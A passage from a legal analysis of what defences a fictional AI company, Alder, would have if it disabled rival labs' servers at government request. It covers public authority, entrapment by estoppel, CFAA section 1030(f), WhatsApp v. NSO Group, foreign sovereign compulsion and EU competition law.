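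Several people charged over the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021 argued that President Trump's speech had authorised them. Trial judges rejected the argument because Trump had not said or clearly implied that breaking in would be legal. Emmerich thought this reasoning was weak, since Hunt had not told Barker that his break-in would be legal either. He argued instead that the defence failed because a president has no power to authorise such a crime. I think that is the better explanation. It would also apply if a president publicly urged Alder to "shut Birch down".

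Trump later pardoned the rioters. A pardon could protect Alder's engineers from federal charges, but not from state charges or Birch's lawsuit, and they could not know in advance whether they would get one.

### Relying on official advice

Someone who asks the right official whether an act is legal, and is wrongly told that it is, may have a different defence, called *entrapment by estoppel*. The courts consider it unfair for the same government to prosecute a person who believed its official.

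Companies can use this defence. In 1973 the Supreme Court heard the case of a Pennsylvania chemical company that had discharged waste into a river. For years the Army Corps of Engineers had read the relevant statute as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The Court held that the company should have been allowed to show the jury that this interpretation had misled it, as *Entrapment by Estoppel* (2010) recounts.

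In the Ninth Circuit, a defendant must show that an official with the power to give the advice knew all the relevant facts and affirmatively said that the conduct was legal. The defendant must also have relied on the advice reasonably. The Ninth Circuit's *Entrapment by Estoppel Defense*, a guide to jury instructions, describes reliance as reasonable if someone who sincerely wanted to obey the law would have accepted the advice without further inquiries.

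For act 4, Alder should therefore describe the whole operation to the Justice Department and ask for a written opinion that it is legal. If the department approved the shutdown of six servers but Alder had not mentioned that a hospital also uses them, the approval would be of little use against later charges over the harm to the hospital. The defence works best where the law is unclear, so it would also be risky to rely on an opinion that damaging a competitor's computers is legal because the President dislikes the competitor.

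### The exception for law enforcement and intelligence

Under section 1030(f) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-crime statute, the Act does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of federal, state and local law enforcement agencies or US intelligence agencies. Where this exception applies, it should also defeat a civil claim under the Act, because that claim depends on a violation.

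The exception does not mention private companies or define lawful authorisation, a phrase that no court had ever interpreted, according to Taterka's *Prosecuting the CIA* (2016). Writing about a dispute over the CIA's search of computers used by Senate staff, Taterka argued that the exception could not excuse a search that violated the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes the exception as covering law enforcement activity that is otherwise permissible. On that reading, an agency needs separate authority to act, such as a warrant.

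The argument against letting Alder rely on the exception while working for the FBI is that Congress names private helpers when it wants to protect them. The federal wiretap law, for example, expressly lets phone companies and others assist with lawful surveillance, and Congress had to pass a new statute to protect phone companies that went beyond what that law allowed. Section 1030(f) has no similar clause for private helpers.

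But the exception covers the activity *of* an agency, and agencies have always used informants and outside technicians. It would be strange if the FBI could lawfully disable a server but the technician who typed the command for it committed a crime. I expect a court would protect a company that carried out an agency's own operation under the agency's control, but would be much less likely to protect one that planned its own operation and told the agency about it.

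Take the earlier example in which Alder shuts down six of Birch's servers for the FBI under a warrant, and suppose that an agent supervises the work. Besides *Yearsley*, Alder has a good argument under section 1030(f) and a good public authority defence. Now change one fact at a time:

- The FBI asks Alder to "deal with" the stolen model, and Alder chooses the servers. The activity then looks like Alder's own.
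- The request comes from the Commerce Secretary, whose letter cites only export law. Disabling an American company's servers is not obviously an investigative or protective activity.
- Officials want Birch's next model delayed because Alder is a more cooperative supplier. No agency has the power to authorise this crime, so neither the exception nor the public authority defence applies.
- No official is involved, but Alder believes that Birch stole its model and wants to destroy the copy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* notes that the ban on hacking appears to cover "hacking back" too.

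Section 1030(f) limits only the federal statute, so California could bring charges under its own computer-crime law. In *In re Neagle* (1890), California charged a federal marshal with murder after he shot a man who was attacking a Supreme Court justice. The Supreme Court freed him because a state cannot punish a federal officer for doing what federal law authorised, if he did no more than was necessary and proper. A contractor under close federal control could argue for the same protection, but it would be less certain to get it than a marshal.

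### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

The litigated case closest to act 4 involves NSO Group, an Israeli company that licenses spyware called Pegasus to governments. In October 2019, WhatsApp and its parent company sued NSO in California, alleging that it had used WhatsApp's servers without permission to send malware to about 1,400 users' phones. NSO argued that it had been acting for foreign governments, which used Pegasus to fight crime and terrorism, and that it therefore shared their immunity.

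In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2021), Judge Forrest of the Ninth Circuit rejected NSO's claim to immunity. Congress set the rules in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which covers foreign states, their agencies and companies they majority-own. NSO was none of these. It had asked for the separate immunity that protects foreign officials for their official acts, but the court held that only individuals can have it. Forrest noted that there was no record of the State Department ever recommending such immunity for a foreign private company.

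Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had taken a broader view of contractors' immunity in *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), granting it to an American security firm that had denied a guard a promotion on Saudi Arabia's instructions. Forrest doubted how much of that reasoning survives, because the Supreme Court has since held that a foreign sovereign's immunity must come from the text of the 1976 Act. The reasoning would be even harder to defend after *GEO Group*, which rejected the idea that a contractor inherits its government's immunity.

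NSO could appeal immediately because it was claiming immunity from suit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023, two and a half years after the trial judge first rejected the claim. The claim failed, but it gave NSO a long delay before WhatsApp eventually got its trial.

In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under the federal computer-crime statute, its Californian equivalent and WhatsApp's terms of service. The exception in section 1030(f) did not help NSO. In an earlier ruling about evidence, Hamilton had found that NSO had not made "even an initial showing" that the exception applied to any of the alleged victims, unsurprisingly, since it does not list foreign agencies. Israeli restrictions on what NSO could disclose did not excuse it from its duty to hand over evidence, according to *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, an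 account by WhatsApp's lawyers, Davis Polk.

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2025), decided that October, Hamilton barred NSO permanently from targeting WhatsApp. She also cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation:

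$$9 \times \$444{,}719 = \$4{,}002{,}471$$

That left $4,447,190, which a company of NSO's size could more easily afford. The injunction was more dangerous, since NSO had told the court that it "would put NSO's entire enterprise at risk". CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* noted that the injunction does not bind NSO's government customers, so a government that wants the work done may find another supplier.

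NSO appealed in November 2025, and Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. The appeal challenges the finding of liability and the remedies, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). NSO was still filing briefs in August 2026, as MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) reported.

If Alder worked for the FBI, it would be in a better position than NSO because it could rely on section 1030(f) and *Yearsley*. If it attacked Birch for a friendly foreign government, such as Britain's, its position would be much the same as NSO's.

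### When a foreign government orders a cartel

Foreign orders carry more weight in American antitrust cases. A company may have a defence if a foreign government forced it to restrict competition, under a doctrine called *foreign sovereign compulsion*. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), oil companies stopped supplying a refiner in New Jersey because Venezuela had forbidden them to sell it Venezuelan oil. A federal trial court held that this was a complete defence to the refiner's boycott claim, since the companies had to obey. The American antitrust agencies interpret the defence narrowly. They look for a threat of severe penalties, and they normally accept the defence only for conduct that could take place entirely in the country that ordered it.

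Courts may also dismiss a case out of *comity*, the respect that one country's courts give to another country's laws and interests. Judges first ask whether the two countries' laws truly conflict. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law allowed their alleged boycott. The Supreme Court found no conflict, because the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by not taking part.

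The most important test of these ideas began in 2005, when American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C manufacturers for fixing export prices and limiting supply. The manufacturers admitted coordinating but said Chinese law required it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in a brief, explaining that exporters had to agree on prices through an official trade body and that customs would not release a shipment unless that body had stamped the contract.

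The buyers pointed to evidence that the arrangement was voluntary, including China's statement to the World Trade Organization that it ended its export controls on vitamin C in 2002. The trial judge did not accept the ministry's account as conclusive, and in 2013 a jury found against the manufacturers, resulting in a judgment of about $147 million. An appeals court overturned it in 2016, holding that American judges had to defer to a foreign government's reasonable explanation of its own law.

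In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. Judges owe such a statement "respectful consideration" but do not have to accept it. They should consider how clear, thorough and well supported it is, why the government made it, how transparent the foreign legal system is, what authority the official had, and whether the statement is consistent with the government's past positions. This caution makes sense because a government that wants to help its exporters has a reason to describe its encouragement as an order.

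The case went back to the appeals court, which ruled for the manufacturers again in August 2021, this time by 2–1. The majority examined the Chinese rules for itself and concluded that they required the companies to coordinate prices and quantities, so the companies could not obey both countries' laws. It then weighed the two countries' interests and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case, sixteen years after it began.

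The result was generous to the manufacturers, because they had negotiated the minimum prices among themselves. American labs that had to pause "on terms that the developers shall agree" would have more trouble defending the terms they chose, partly because comity protects relations with a foreign country, and a federal agency does not need that kind of respect from a federal court.

The vitamin C ruling might help a foreign chipmaker whose own government ordered it not to supply Birch, but it would not help a foreign lab that damaged Birch's computers in California, because no foreign government has authority to order such damage there.

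### An American order in a European case

Suppose the Commerce Department forbids Alder to supply its models outside the United States without a licence. Alder therefore restricts access for Cypress, a fictional French lab whose products run on those models. Cypress complains to the European Commission that Alder has abused a dominant position.

The EU has its own rule on conduct required by law. In *Ladbroke* (1997), a British bookmaker complained about the companies that ran betting on French horse races. The EU's Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. The rules do not apply if national law requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. They still apply if the law leaves companies some freedom and the companies use it to restrict competition further.

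*CIF* (2003) concerned an Italian law that made match manufacturers belong to a consortium, which divided production among its members. The Court of Justice explained what happens when such a law itself conflicts with EU competition rules:

1. National competition authorities must refuse to apply the law.
2. They cannot punish companies for what the law required them to do before that decision became final.
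3. They can punish companies that continue afterwards.
4. If the law only encouraged or made it easier to restrict competition, they can punish past conduct too, though they should treat the law as a reason for a lower penalty.

If these rules protected Alder, they would cover only its refusal to supply what the American order prohibited. Alder might also have to show that it applied for a licence, because if a company could have obtained one and never asked, its refusal to supply was its own choice. If Alder also stopped selling Cypress the older models that the order did not mention, it could be fined for that.

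But both cases were about the laws of EU countries, and it is less certain that an American order counts as a defence. When an EU country requires a cartel, the Commission can take that country to court. It has no such power over the United States, so a broad defence would let the American government suspend EU competition law inside Europe. On the other hand, a company whose managers face prison in America is no freer to choose than an Italian match manufacturer was. The Commission would probably hesitate to fine Alder for obeying a clear order backed by serious penalties. It might still order Alder to resume supplying Cypress, and then Alder could not obey both orders.

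The law is much clearer when a government permits conduct without requiring it. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters argued that the EU should not punish them because a US statute exempted export cartels from American antitrust law. The Court of Justice disagreed because the statute allowed such cartels but did not require them. The same reasoning would apply to almost everything that might protect a training pause in the United States. A section 708 agreement is voluntary, a state pause statute would only permit the pause, and the Schiff–Banks bill would let labs decide for themselves. The EU could therefore still fine Alder even if it had a complete defence in Texas.

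### Disrupting a foreign rival

Officials may find act 4 more attractive against a foreign lab. Suppose a US intelligence agency asks Alder to disable Cypress's servers in France. Section 1030(f) covers the "intelligence activity" of such agencies, and Alder would argue that this includes the operation. But an operation meant to disrupt a company, rather than to learn about it, may be a *covert action*. A covert action requires a written finding by the President, which cannot authorise a violation of the Constitution or a federal statute. Alder would want proof that the finding exists, but the agency may refuse to provide it.

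Cypress could also sue in California. The federal computer-crime statute protects foreign computers whose use affects American commerce, and American courts sometimes hear such cases from foreign victims. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit revived a suit against NSO by 18 journalists based in El Salvador, according to Bloomberg Law's *El Salavdor-Based Reporters Revive Spying Suit Against NSO Group* (2025). The US government could try to end Cypress's case by claiming that the evidence was a state secret. If the government did not admit any role, Alder might be unable to prove that anyone had authorised the attack.

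None of this would protect Alder in France. EU countries must make serious interference with computer systems a crime, and a French judge would not treat an American request as permission to commit it there. The United States might refuse to extradite Alder's engineers, but Spain could arrest them if they went there on holiday. French courts could also seize Alder's assets in France to pay Cypress. The *Ladbroke* rule would not apply, because it concerns competition law.

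Alder might claim that it shared the immunity of the United States. The claim would have little chance unless Washington supported it, which would mean admitting to an attack on a company in an allied country. China's government told an American court that it had ordered the vitamin C cartel. NSO claimed that it had acted as a government's agent, but no government publicly supported the claim.
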